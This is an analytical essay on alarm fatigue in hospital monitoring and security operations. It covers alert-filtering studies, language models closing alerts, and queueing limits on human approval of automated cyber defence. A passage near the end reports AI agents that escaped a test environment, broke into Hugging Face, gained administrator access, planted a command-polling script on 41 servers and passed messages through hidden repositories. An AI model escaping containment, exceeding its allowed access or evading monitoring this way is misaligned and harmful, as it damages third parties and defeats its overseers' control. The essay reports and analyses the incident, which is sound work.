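*Effect of Nursing Interventions on Physiologic Monitor Alarm Rates* (Mammone, 2014) tested two changes to low-oxygen alarms together in a neuroscience intensive care unit in San Francisco. The unit lowered the alarm limit from 90% to 88% and lengthened the delay from 5 to 15 seconds, while a second unit kept the old settings. Low-oxygen alarms fell from 0.85 to 0.30 per patient per hour in the first unit and rose slightly, from 0.81 to 0.90, in the second. The 65% reduction meant about 13 fewer alarms per patient per day, but the trial can't separate the effect of the lower limit from that of the longer delay.

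Mammone concludes that the new settings safely reduced nonactionable alarms, but she counted low-oxygen alarms without judging whether each was actionable, and she did not time the nurses. Her evidence on harm is a count of emergencies in which a patient's heart stopped or breathing failed. These fell from six to three in the first unit and from three to one in the second between the six months before the change and the six months after. The counts are too small to show whether the new settings made emergencies noticeably more or less common.

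Fresh electrodes should prevent invalid alarms, because poor contact with the skin produces noise that can trigger a false arrhythmia alarm. When nurses changed the electrodes daily in a study by Cvach and colleagues (2013), which Yousefinya and colleagues summarize, alarms per bed fell by 47% in one unit and 44% in another, but the number of high-priority alarms stayed the same.

The nurses in Mammone's first unit also changed electrodes daily, after rubbing the skin with fine abrasive paper. Artifact alarms fell by 27% there, but they fell by 30% in the comparison unit, which did nothing new. Without that comparison, the electrode changes would have seemed to cause the whole reduction. The changes had no detectable effect on critical arrhythmia alarms or on the share of these that were false. They may still have reduced less serious arrhythmia alarms, because the rate of all arrhythmia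 alarms fell from 14.1 to 5.4 per patient per hour while it rose in the other unit. But with only one unit in each group, a few patients with unusually frequent alarms could have produced that difference.

### Huddles about the noisiest patients

Unlike a new default, which applies to every patient, individual alarm settings have to be decided one patient at a time. *Safety Huddle Intervention for Reducing Physiologic Monitor Alarms* (Stemler, 2018) reports a randomized trial of a way to make those decisions at Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. Eight units already held a daily safety huddle, a short meeting of nurses and doctors about risks to patients. The researchers paired similar units and flipped a coin to choose which one in each pair would add alarms to the agenda. On weekdays, they gave the nurse leading the huddle in those units a sheet on up to four patients whose monitors had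 produced the most high-priority alarms in the previous four hours.

Staff agreed on a change in 362 of 580 discussions and nearly always carried it out. The most common change was to stop monitoring the child altogether (32%), usually because the child had improved since admission. The next most common were monitoring only when the child was asleep or unsupervised (24%) and widening the heart-rate limits (13%).

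Children whose alarms staff discussed in a huddle had 135 fewer alarms in the next 24 hours than in the previous 24. Patients with very frequent alarms tend to have fewer later anyway, and similar patients whom staff did not discuss had 38 fewer. The difference was 97 alarms per patient per day, but staff chose which patients to discuss rather than selecting them at random.

The units as a whole did not become quieter. Each unit discussed fewer than one patient a day on average, and new patients with many alarms kept arriving. The researchers calculate that on a 20-bed unit with 1,200 alarms a day, discussing this many patients would remove about 61 alarms, or 5%. They recommend starting with default settings and delays, and using huddles for the patients who still have many alarms.

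The trial measured the number of alarms, not how quickly nurses responded. In a safety check of the patients discussed, the researchers found no cardiac arrests and 26 calls to the rapid response team, none of which they attributed to the changes. This makes serious harm from the changes unlikely, but it doesn't show that patients benefited.

### Training and response times

Yousefinya and colleagues trained 60 intensive care nurses in southern Iran in six four-hour sessions on topics such as electrodes, delays and alarm limits. They observed the unit for 100 hours before the training and 100 hours after, and timed responses to alarms. The average response time fell from 51.9 to 30.8 seconds, and false alarms fell from 552 to 255.

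This is consistent with fewer false alarms leading to faster responses, but the number of true alarms also rose, from 141 to 262. Training nurses wouldn't explain that increase, so either the patients were different in the second period or the observers classified alarms differently. Sicker patients could explain the faster responses even if the nurses hadn't changed. The study had no comparison unit that might have revealed this.

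The researchers also report that the share of alarms that received an effective response, meaning someone checked the cause and dealt with it, rose from 39% to 47%. But the number of effective responses fell from 270 to 245, so the share rose only because there were fewer alarms.

### Software that filters monitor alarms

*Computational approaches to alleviate alarm fatigue in intensive care medicine* (Chromik, Klopfenstein and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 69 publications on software and devices. Most aimed to remove invalid alarms, and many used recordings from a 2015 competition on false arrhythmia alarms. The reviewers found no standard measure of alarm fatigue and looked for reductions in alarms or noise, so they go too far in seeing "strong evidence" that such systems can alleviate alarm fatigue. They also expected a bias in favor of the systems, because the people who build one often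 write the study that tests it.

Other approaches may be more effective than removing invalid alarms. *Discrepancies between Promised and Actual AI Capabilities*, a review of continuous monitoring on hospital wards, describes a study that applied filters to data from 716 patients. *Alert burden when monitoring patients’ vital signs continuously at home* reports a similar comparison for patients at home. The table gives the median number of alarms per patient per day.

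| Filter | Hospital wards | At home |
|---|---|---|
| None | 137 | 74 |
| Artifacts removed | 101 | 67 |
| Artifacts removed, and clinical criteria applied | 19 | 5 |

The clinical criterion was a minimum duration on the wards and a combination of duration and severity at home. These criteria removed far more alarms than artifact removal did, and neither requires machine learning. A minimum duration is a form of alarm delay, so it has the same drawback as other delays.

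These figures all measure reductions in alarms. The SHEPHERD trial measured harm to patients, but it tested adding alerts rather than filtering them. *Surveillance of high-risk early postsurgical patients for real-time detection of complications* reports that 39.1% of patients had a new disability three months after surgery when wireless monitors alerted ward nurses, compared with 43.7% under standard care. The pandemic stopped the trial early, and all 230 patients with monitors came from one hospital, so the researchers report the difference without claiming that the monitors had an effect. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care* reports limited evidence that AI-based monitoring reduces illness or death.

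### Requirements for hospitals in 2026

The Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, require accredited American hospitals to improve the safety of their clinical alarm systems. The goals replaced the National Patient Safety Goals, but OR Manager's *Joint Commission releases National Performance Goal briefs* (2025) reports that they added no new requirements.

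Device makers also have an international standard, IEC 60601-1-8. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* explains that a 2020 amendment to the standard defines an alarm as actionable if it calls for an intervention within a certain time to prevent or counteract a patient's decline. The time allowed depends on the alarm's priority. If researchers adopted this definition, their counts of actionable alarms would be easier to compare.

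### Quieter intrusion detection rules

A few rules caused most of the needless work at the SOC that Teuwen and Zambon studied. Only 791 of roughly 290,000 rules produced alerts that analysts were meant to investigate, and about 80% of those 791 averaged less than one alert a day. The researchers examined 54 noisy rules for design faults, then compared 182 rules to see which design choices affected the number of needless alerts. The table shows some of the statistically significant results. Log4j is widely used logging software with a serious security flaw.

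| Design choice | Rules compared | Change in needless alerts per rule per day |
|---|---|---|
| Match the malicious activity itself instead of a proxy for it | 81 rules for various exploits | −0.41, from 0.51 |
| Alert only if the attack succeeded | 9 rules for Log4j attacks | −2.71, from 7.45 |
| Limit how often the rule can fire | 9 rules for Log4j attacks | −7.39, from 7.45 |
| Match a more general characteristic | 21 rules for scanning | +1.27 |

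The rule for "Go-http-client" uses that name as a proxy for malware. A rule can check whether an attack succeeded by looking at the server's reply. For example, one noisy rule fires whenever someone requests the administrator page of ColdFusion, a web platform, even on servers that don't run ColdFusion. A better version would fire only if the server granted access.

Throttling, which limits how often a rule can fire, had the largest effect, but the estimate comes from only nine rules. A throttled rule might give at most one alert a minute for each source address, while the ordinary traffic logs still record every connection. This removes repeated interruptions, but an analyst who gets a single alert about a harmless program still has to work out that it is harmless.

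A tier-2 analyst then redesigned some of the noisiest rules. On a public data set of simulated attacks, the new versions produced 52 alerts instead of 669 and still detected every successful attack. Over 27 days at the SOC, they produced 167,245 fewer alerts than the originals, a 98% reduction.

This result, too, is a reduction in alerts, and the test at the SOC provides little evidence about missed attacks. At its usual rate, that SOC would expect about three incidents in 27 days, and other rules might have detected those anyway. The new rules also deliberately ignore failed attacks. Usually that loses nothing, but scans preceded the database break-in at Yang and colleagues' SOC.

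### Grouping alerts

Analysts can also save time by judging similar alerts together. DeepCASE, a research system, examines each alert along with the alerts that preceded it on the same machine. A neural network estimates which earlier alerts are relevant, and the system groups similar sequences. An analyst labels a sample from each group, and the whole group takes the label of the riskiest sequence in the sample. New alerts that resemble a group get its label automatically. Alerts that don't fit any group, or that contain something new to the system, go to an analyst.

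This works less well when almost all alerts are irrelevant. Teuwen, Baggen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Ruleset Tuning and Data Imbalance*, tested DeepCASE on 24.5 million alerts from one SOC, of which 616 came from attacks they had replayed. When they created less imbalanced versions of the data by switching off noisy rules, as SOCs often do, DeepCASE found more of the attack alerts and sent fewer irrelevant ones to analysts. The imbalance between attack and irrelevant alerts affected its performance at least 20 times as strongly as the size or variety of the data did.

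A likely reason is that when an attack resembles many harmless sequences, a system designed to be right as often as possible will label the attack harmless too. The study doesn't show how well DeepCASE would work in practice, because the researchers copied some of the test attacks into the training data to give it examples to learn from.

Switching off noisy rules removed 99.6% of the irrelevant alerts before DeepCASE processed any. About 98,000 alerts remained over five weeks, or 2,700 a day, and at most about one in 160 came from an attack.

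### Language models that close alerts

Large language models can read an alert and the related logs, then close the alert or pass it to an analyst. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested several models on 100 alerts, half of them true. Claude 4.5 Sonnet recognized all 50 true alerts and 46 of the 50 false ones. GPT-5 did slightly better overall. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and older model, recognized only 32 of the false alerts and missed seven of the true ones.

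True alerts make up a much smaller share of alerts in a SOC than in this test. If one alert in 10,000 were true and Claude passed on 8% of false alerts, as it did here, analysts would receive about 800 false alerts for each true one. Claude found all 50 true alerts in the test, but its actual miss rate could still be as high as about 6%.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports much less encouraging results. Language models reviewed every alert from a detection system that had caught 39 attacks, about 53% of the total. They closed about 90% of the false alerts, but they also closed every alert for 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks (31% to 44%), leaving nothing in the analysts' queue to show that those attacks had happened.

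The researchers then tried two ways to miss fewer attacks. The first let the model close an alert only if it rated its confidence at 0.9 or higher and the risk below 0.9. The second used an agent that could investigate with tools before deciding. The table compares both with flash-lite, one of the models tested. The figures for the confidence rule are calculated from the reported changes.

| Who closes alerts | False alerts left per day | Attacks that still have an alert |
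|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 32.7 | 53% |
| Flash-lite | 2.7 | 30% |
| Flash-lite with the confidence rule | 7.3 | 38% |
| Agent with tools | 18.7 | 47% |

Each way of keeping more attacks also kept more false alerts, much as lowering an ordinary detection threshold does. Invented evidence did not cause the losses, since no answer cited an event that was missing from the logs. When the researchers repeated the triage of 169 alerts, the model reached its original verdict on every one, so running it twice and comparing the answers would not have revealed these mistakes.

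The two evaluations don't contradict each other, because they used different models and different alerts. But a good score on a balanced set of alerts doesn't guarantee that a model will keep most attacks in a working queue. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) introduces a more realistic test, in which a model starts with one alert and must search a live log system for evidence, as an analyst would. It argues that existing automated methods have not reliably kept both missed attacks and unnecessary escalations low.

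Developers' evaluations of their own systems need particular care. *CORTEX* (2025) reports that its system of several cooperating agents produces substantially fewer false positives than a single agent. A SOC would also need to know how many real attacks the system dismisses as false alarms, preferably from an independent evaluation. None of these evaluations shows whether analysts who receive the shorter queue respond faster or prevent more damage.

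### Alarms that show how likely the danger is

A system can show how likely each alarm is to be true instead of suppressing the doubtful ones. Suppose that 10 of 100 alarms are true, and that software marks 20 of the 100 as "likely", including 8 of the true ones. Then 40% of the "likely" alarms are true, compared with 2.5% of the others. A nurse can go to the "likely" alarms at once and check the rest from the central station.

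Most monitors already grade alarms by severity, but not by how likely they are to be real. An alarm for a stopped heart gets the most urgent tone even if loose electrodes cause most such alarms. Staff do respond to severity, as they did in the Swedish emergency departments, but they can't judge from the tone whether to believe the alarm.

There is little evidence that showing the likelihood that an alarm is real helps. Wickens and Colcombe's student pilots gained no general benefit from an intermediate warning for uncertain conflicts. In hospitals, the closest approach in Chromik and colleagues' review is to predict which patients will deteriorate and give their alarms priority, which requires good predictions. *Discrepancies between Promised and Actual AI Capabilities* describes a model meant to distinguish stable patients from those about to have a serious adverse event. It scored about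 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.77 to 0.99 at recognizing patients with high early-warning scores, but nurses can calculate those scores without it.

How well a graded alarm works also depends on whether people still check the lowest grade. If the nurse in the example stops checking the other 80 alarms, she misses two of the ten true ones, just as she would if the software had suppressed them.

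### The objection to filtering

Filtering can suppress true alarms, which is the main objection to it, but people who ignore alarms also miss true ones. The fair comparison is therefore with what they would catch without the filter. If analysts have time to open only 30% of their alerts and choose them at random, they will see roughly 30% of the attacks in the queue. If flash-lite closes most of the alerts first, they can open the rest and see 56% of those attacks. But a team that has time to open more than about 56% of the original queue at random would catch more attacks without the model. Real analysts choose better than at random, so the model would probably have to keep more attacks than this comparison suggests to be worth using.

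Filtering may also make true alarms so rare that people miss the few that remain. Flash-lite closed about 90% of false alerts and roughly half of the alerts from attacks, so attacks made up a larger share of the remaining queue but appeared less often. If the filter removed 44% of attack alerts, an analyst who used to see one every nine days would see one about every 16 days, and might have less practice at recognizing them.

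A filter's mistakes, like those of a muted rule, are hard to see. Analysts can reread a random sample of closed alerts, but if they find no attacks in 300, they can only be fairly sure that fewer than about 1% of the closed alerts were attacks. If one alert in 10,000 is true, the filter could be closing every attack and still pass that test. Replaying known attacks takes much less work, but it only shows whether the filter keeps alerts for attacks that someone has already thought of.

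## What false-positive rate human approval of cyber defense could tolerate

Software that detects an attack can often respond automatically, for example by blocking an address or disconnecting a server. If human approval is required, it may do so only after a person consents. Approval can prevent wrongful blocks, but only if the person still reads each request and answers before the attacker does the damage. On a network with a million events and two detected attacks a day, the highest false-positive rate that allows this could be anywhere from 1 in 500,000 to about 1 in 1,200. The range is wide mainly because there is little evidence on how many false requests people can receive and still take the next one seriously.

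### The case against asking first

Critics of approval can argue as follows:

1. Attacks are rare, so most requests for approval are false.
2. People who receive mostly false requests begin to discount them.
3. Someone who discounts requests answers late or answers without checking.
4. Approval therefore either delays the defense or adds nothing to it.

An approval system can limit its requests to alerts backed by strong evidence, even though most alerts are false because attacks are rare. The router at the supercomputing center that Yang and colleagues studied blocks traffic only on patterns that the SOC is very confident about. By their counts, about 61% of the alerts it acted on came from attack attempts and about 39% from benign triggers. If each block had required human approval, most of the requests would have been justified, provided that blocking a failed attack counts as justified.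 But requiring strong evidence also leaves more attacks unreported.

People also don't always discount alarms that are mostly false. Students in a study by Manzey and colleagues kept checking such alarms as long as a check was quick and they had no extra task. An approver who has other duties and must search several logs for an uncertain answer is more likely to discount requests than one who sees a few clear requests a day.

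A person who has stopped checking requests can refuse or approve them all. If 1% of requests are justified, refusing them all leaves the network undefended, and approving them all causes 99 wrongful blocks for each justified one. Distrust should lead to refusals, while habit or a wish to clear the queue could lead to approvals. Automatic approval is plausible because some analysts in Moosmann and colleagues' study relied on the security software's own verdict.

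A high approval rate would not prove that people approve without checking. The same is true when AI agents ask users for permission before running a command or changing a file. If 2% of an agent's requests are harmful, a user who checks perfectly approves 98% of all requests, and a user who never checks approves 100%. Researchers could hardly tell these users apart by their approval rates. They would learn more by planting harmful requests and measuring how often users approve them.

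The conclusion also depends on an unstated premise, that the attacker does serious harm before a late answer arrives. Testing this premise requires comparing the delay with the speed of real attacks.

### Trust, capacity and delay

An approver may stop believing the requests, receive more than there is time to answer, or answer too late. Each of these sets its own limit on the false-positive rate. To put numbers on them, assume the following:

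- The network produces 1,000,000 events a day, two of which are attacks. The software detects both and sends one request for each.
- Answering a request takes five minutes on average.
- For the capacity limit, nine analysts each spend eight hours a day on requests and nothing else, which gives 72 staff-hours.
- For the delay limit, one approver is on duty at every hour of the day and answers requests in order. Requests arrive at random, and some take much longer to answer than others.

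The million events and two attacks come from Axelsson, and the number of analysts, nine, matches the SOC that Yang and colleagues studied. The five minutes per alert is a guess. Layman and Roden's students needed about 20 seconds per alert, while the analysts in Moosmann and colleagues' earlier experiment took a median of ten minutes.

The trust limit depends on the lowest PPV at which a person still takes requests seriously. With two true requests a day, a minimum PPV of 50% allows two false ones, 10% allows 18, and 1% allows 198.

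Capacity is simple division, since 72 hours contain 864 five-minute periods.

Delay depends on how busy the approver is. One person can answer 12 requests an hour, or 288 a day. The load is the share of that number that actually arrives. In the standard model of a queue with random arrivals and exponentially distributed handling times, the average time from request to answer is

**5 minutes ÷ (1 − load)**

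At half load this comes to 10 minutes, and at 90% load to 50 minutes.

| Limit | Requests per day | False requests | PPV | Highest false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, if PPV must be at least 50% | 4 | 2 | 50% | 1 in 500,000 |
| Trust, if PPV must be at least 10% | 20 | 18 | 10% | 1 in 56,000 |
| Trust, if PPV must be at least 1% | 200 | 198 | 1% | 1 in 5,050 |
| Delay, 10 minutes on average | 144 | 142 | 1.4% | 1 in 7,000 |
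| Delay, 50 minutes on average | 259 | 257 | 0.8% | 1 in 3,900 |
| Capacity, 72 staff-hours | 864 | 862 | 0.2% | 1 in 1,160 |

If people need a PPV of 10% or more, trust is by far the strictest limit. At that PPV, a single approver gets 20 requests a day and is idle most of the time, and the average answer takes about 5.4 minutes. Raising the PPV to 50% would cut that by only 18 seconds. If people can tolerate a PPV of 1%, delay becomes about as important as trust, because the average answer would take 16 minutes at 200 requests a day.

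A detector with a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 would send about 102 requests a day, and one approver could answer each in just under eight minutes on average. That workload is manageable, and the delay is probably acceptable. But only about 2% of the requests would be true, so whether anyone could use the detector depends entirely on trust.

The capacity figure is too high. Nine people who work five days a week supply about 51 staff-hours a day, enough for 617 requests. A team that receives as many requests as it can answer will also build up a growing backlog, because approvers can't save idle time from quiet hours for busy ones. Three approvers who share one queue could answer 778 requests a day, 90% of 864, with an average delay of about 19 minutes. That corresponds to a false-positive rate of about 1 in 1,300.

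The delay figures are averages, and some requests would take much longer. At half load, one request in 20 would take more than 30 minutes, and at 90% load, one in 20 would take more than two and a half hours. If every request took exactly five minutes to handle, the average delay would fall from 10 minutes to 7.5 at half load and from 50 minutes to 27.5 at 90% load.

Every figure in the table also depends on what counts as one request. Axelsson assumed that an attack leaves traces in ten records. If each record produced its own request, two attacks would yield 20 true requests, and a 50% floor would allow 20 false ones instead of two. PPV would look better, but the approver would have ten times as many requests to answer.

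Real attacks can be far more repetitive. The database break-in at Yang and colleagues' SOC set off 1,101 alerts within about three and a half hours. One person spending five minutes on each would need about 92 hours. Nearly all the alerts concerned one server, so a sensible system would send a single request to disconnect it. The model's assumption of random arrivals is therefore weakest during an attack, when it matters most. Sawyer and colleagues warned that attackers may also cause false alarms on purpose, so a team should plan for unusual days as well as ordinary ones.

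Existing alert volumes are well above these limits. The router left more than 16 times as many alerts as nine analysts could answer at five minutes each, so that SOC could conceivably require human approval for only a small selection of them.

### Where the 50% and 70% floors come from

Trust could be the strictest limit by a wide margin, so the floor matters more than any other number here. The best-known candidate is 50%. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, Layman and Roden, citing Axelsson, call a 50% share of false alarms "conservatively the upper threshold a human operator can tolerate" before performance suffers.

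Axelsson wrote in 2000 that nobody had run experiments on how many false alarms people tolerate in intrusion detection, so he borrowed from research on plant control in settings such as power stations, paper mills and large ships. He took these studies to indicate that a limit of 50% false alarms was already too lenient, because most operators would have lost faith in the device at that rate. He also believed that a low PPV would teach a security officer to ignore all alarms, even if there were few enough to investigate every one. Trust would then be a separate limit from capacity, but he offers this as a belief and calls for more research.

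Layman and Roden's experiment can't confirm the 50% floor, because it compared only two groups, one with 50% false alerts and one with 86%. They suggest that people may miss more attacks only when true alarms are much rarer.

They also describe an experiment by Dutt and colleagues (2012) that suggests the opposite. People who had trained on alarms that were 52% true later recognized more attacks, and raised fewer false alarms of their own, than people who had trained on alarms that were 12% true. Both groups were tested on the same alarms, 32% of which were true. Training on mostly false alarms seems to have made people worse at the task. This may be because they came to distrust the alarms, in which case the remedy would be fewer false alarms, or because they saw too few attacks to learn from, in which case it would be training.

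People also cite a 70% minimum, but it applies to reliability, the share of all the system's judgments that are correct. Wickens and Dixon proposed it in a 2007 review of earlier experiments as the level below which an automated aid was worse than none. The events that mattered were common in those experiments, but attacks are so rare in Axelsson's scenario that a detector that never raises an alarm is 99.998% reliable. A detector could wrongly flag almost 300,000 harmless events a day and still be 70% reliable, so the figure is not a useful standard for cyber defense.

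Other evidence suggests that there is no single minimum PPV. Getty and colleagues' participants slowed down at a PPV between 39% and 25%, but slowing down was the best strategy under the study's bonus scheme. Manzey and colleagues' students kept checking at a PPV of 10% when checks were quick. On the pediatric unit in Philadelphia, far fewer than one alarm in a hundred needed action, but nurses still reached the patients who needed it in under a minute on average, probably because they had other cues.

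A floor of 10% therefore seems defensible for an approver who can check quickly and has little other work. A floor of 1% is possible if the approver has good cues, but that assumption needs testing before a defense relies on it. A floor of 50% would be cautious, but few detectors could meet it without missing many attacks.

### How fast attackers move

A queue of 10 or 50 minutes is shorter than the response to the database break-in, which took almost three and a half hours from the first alert. According to Yang and colleagues, the attacker connected to the server at 3:42 in the morning and downloaded three files to it at 3:44. In that same minute, the server scanned 250 outside machines within five seconds, which set off the first alert. An analyst recognized the attack and cut off the server at 7:11. By then, the server had tried to guess passwords over 5,164 connections.

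If the first alert had triggered an approval request, an approver with an average delay of 50 minutes would have disconnected the server at about 4:34. The SOC lost most of its time before anyone recognized the attack. But no person could have stopped the scan of 250 machines, which took five seconds. Human approval can limit an attack that lasts for hours, but it is too slow to prevent harm done in the first minute.

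The model's approver is also always on duty. The SOC that Yang and colleagues studied operates around the clock, but with fewer people outside working hours, when most attacks started. It discovered most attacks during working hours, typically between 8 and 10 a.m., and discoveries were most common on Mondays and least common on Sundays. The researchers found no evidence that attackers deliberately chose to start outside working hours, and time zones may explain the pattern. An attack that begins at night may wait much longer for a person than any queue calculation implies.

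AI agents can now carry out attacks without a person directing each step. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI reports that the agents went from running code on a single worker to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and installed a script there that fetched new commands every five seconds.

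Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* adds up the recorded daily totals to 17,613 actions by the agents. The first was in the early hours of July 9, and Hugging Face cut off access on July 13, so the agents averaged one action every 19 to 24 seconds, although many of the actions took place outside Hugging Face's production systems. At this pace, the agents would take about 25 to 30 actions during a 10-minute delay and 125 to 160 during a 50-minute delay.

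Still, 50 minutes is only about 6% of 13 hours. If Hugging Face had detected the first intrusion at once, even a slow approver could have stopped most of the escalation, provided one approval was enough. An approver who had to approve disconnecting each of the 41 servers separately, at five minutes each, would need almost three and a half hours, and the agents could keep moving to new machines meanwhile. Each request should therefore cover a whole containment plan.

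### Alerts and human response in July 2026

The two companies' accounts cover noticing an attack in more detail than approving a response. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that language models sorting its security data flagged the compromise by connecting several signals. But the agents had moved through several of the company's internal systems over a weekend. They entered production on Saturday, July 11, and Hugging Face cut them off on Monday.

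Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that its alerts did not always reach a person quickly before. The change doesn't show whether someone saw an early alert and discounted it, which would be alarm fatigue, or nobody saw one until Monday, which would be a staffing problem.

OpenAI was slower to notice the activity on its own systems. Its agents began tampering with an internal software store on July 9, but the alert that started the company's response came on July 19, from a monitoring tool that had picked up unusual activity involving the accounts that control access. The next day OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the intrusion at Hugging Face. Within the first hours of July 20, responders had removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 software repositories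 the agents had used to exchange messages.

Responders therefore acted within about a day of the alert, after the agents had been active for ten days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company as admitting that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". As at Target, this doesn't show whether alarm fatigue delayed the response. Removing human approval would have helped only if the software had recognized the attack.

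OpenAI later ran its automatic reviewer, software that checks what its agents do, on records from the incident and reports that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. This is encouraging evidence of the reviewer's sensitivity, but the company knew which records to test. Whether a person could act on the warnings also depends on how many harmless actions the reviewer flags. If agents took a million harmless actions a day and the reviewer flagged one in a thousand, it would produce 1,000 false requests a day, too many for nine analysts to answer.

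### A router that blocks without asking

The clearest working example of automatic defense is the supercomputing center's router, which drops traffic to or from an address that has set off certain alerts. Between December 2020 and July 2022, it handled 6,474,204 alerts, 44.9% of the total, without involving an analyst.

That is about 11,200 alerts a day. If a person spent five minutes approving each block, the SOC would need about 930 staff-hours a day, 13 times what its nine members could supply. Staff could hardly have judged each of these alerts carefully, so the alternatives to automatic blocking were not blocking at all or approving the blocks in bulk.

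People still control the router because they choose which patterns it acts on. They approve each rule once instead of approving every block. After studying the database break-in, the SOC added a rule that blocks repeated login attempts like those the captured server had made. This scales well, but a mistake in a rule affects every case that matches it.

The break-in also shows the limits of such rules. The router blocked the attacker's scans of at least 35 machines inside the network, but it did not prevent the original break-in or stop the captured server from attacking outside machines. Those attacks continued until an analyst stepped in at 7:11. Rules strict enough to run unsupervised will usually leave some of the most serious decisions to people.

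Some of the router's wrongful blocks probably hit security firms that the SOC had hired. Blocking a scan by one of these firms may spoil a test, but it doesn't stop a researcher's work. Yang and colleagues did not measure the harm from wrongful blocks, so the router's record can't show that automatic blocking generally does little harm. It does show that a SOC can tolerate a system that is wrong about two times in five if each mistake is small and temporary.

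### Which actions need permission

People who favor human approval worry that automatic defenses will make larger mistakes. An automatic defense that disconnects the wrong server can stop a company's sales or a hospital's records system, and it can make the same mistake on every machine at once. Practitioners seem to share this concern. Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 of them, and 18 wanted a human involved. Target's security team had turned off the function that deleted malware automatically.

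Others would let the software act immediately if someone can reverse the action, and have a person review it afterward. Yang and colleagues suggest something similar for nights and weekends, when software might stop an attack from spreading before people can investigate. They add that where to set the boundaries is still an open question.

The same reasoning as for the response threshold can help to set them. Let D be the extra harm that a real attack does while a request waits, and B the cost of a wrongful block until someone reverses it. Suppose that a person checks each case either way, before or after the block, and always judges correctly. Acting first is then cheaper on average when

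**PPV × D > (1 − PPV) × B**

With a PPV of 1% and $5,000 of extra harm from waiting, acting first is cheaper only if a wrongful block costs less than about $50. Blocking an unknown outside address for half an hour may well cost less than that, but disconnecting a server that customers are using will usually cost far more. With a PPV of 50%, acting first is cheaper whenever a wrongful block costs less than the harm from waiting.

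A lower PPV gives more reason to ask a person, but it also makes people stop taking the requests seriously. When nearly all requests are justified, people will probably trust them, but there is much less need to ask. Approval is most useful between these extremes, for actions that would do serious harm if wrong and that the software requests infrequently. On the network in the table, with a 10% floor for PPV, that means about 20 requests a day and a false-positive rate of at most 1 in 56,000 for those actions. Less harmful actions could run automatically at a much higher false-positive rate.

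A temporary block can combine the two approaches. The software blocks for 30 minutes and asks a person whether to extend the block. One approver at half load would answer 95% of requests within that time, so attackers would seldom benefit from the delay. A wrongful block would end by itself even if the approver had stopped reading requests. But a real attacker could then continue after 30 minutes, so the software would have to renew the block if the suspicious activity resumed.

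Some actions can't be fully reversed. Nobody can restore a deleted file without a backup, and reconnecting a server doesn't undo the interruption to sales or treatment. Reviewing these actions afterward, however soon, can't reduce the harm from a mistake and can only help prevent a repeat.

The SOC's nine analysts could not review all 11,200 daily blocks afterward, just as they could not approve them all beforehand. They could check a random sample of 100 in a little over eight hours, which would be enough to notice a sharp rise in the share of wrongful blocks. They could also rely partly on complaints, because people who lose access to a system tend to report it. This makes wrongful blocks easier to discover than missed attacks, which can go unnoticed for months, but only if the people affected know whom to tell and someone answers them.
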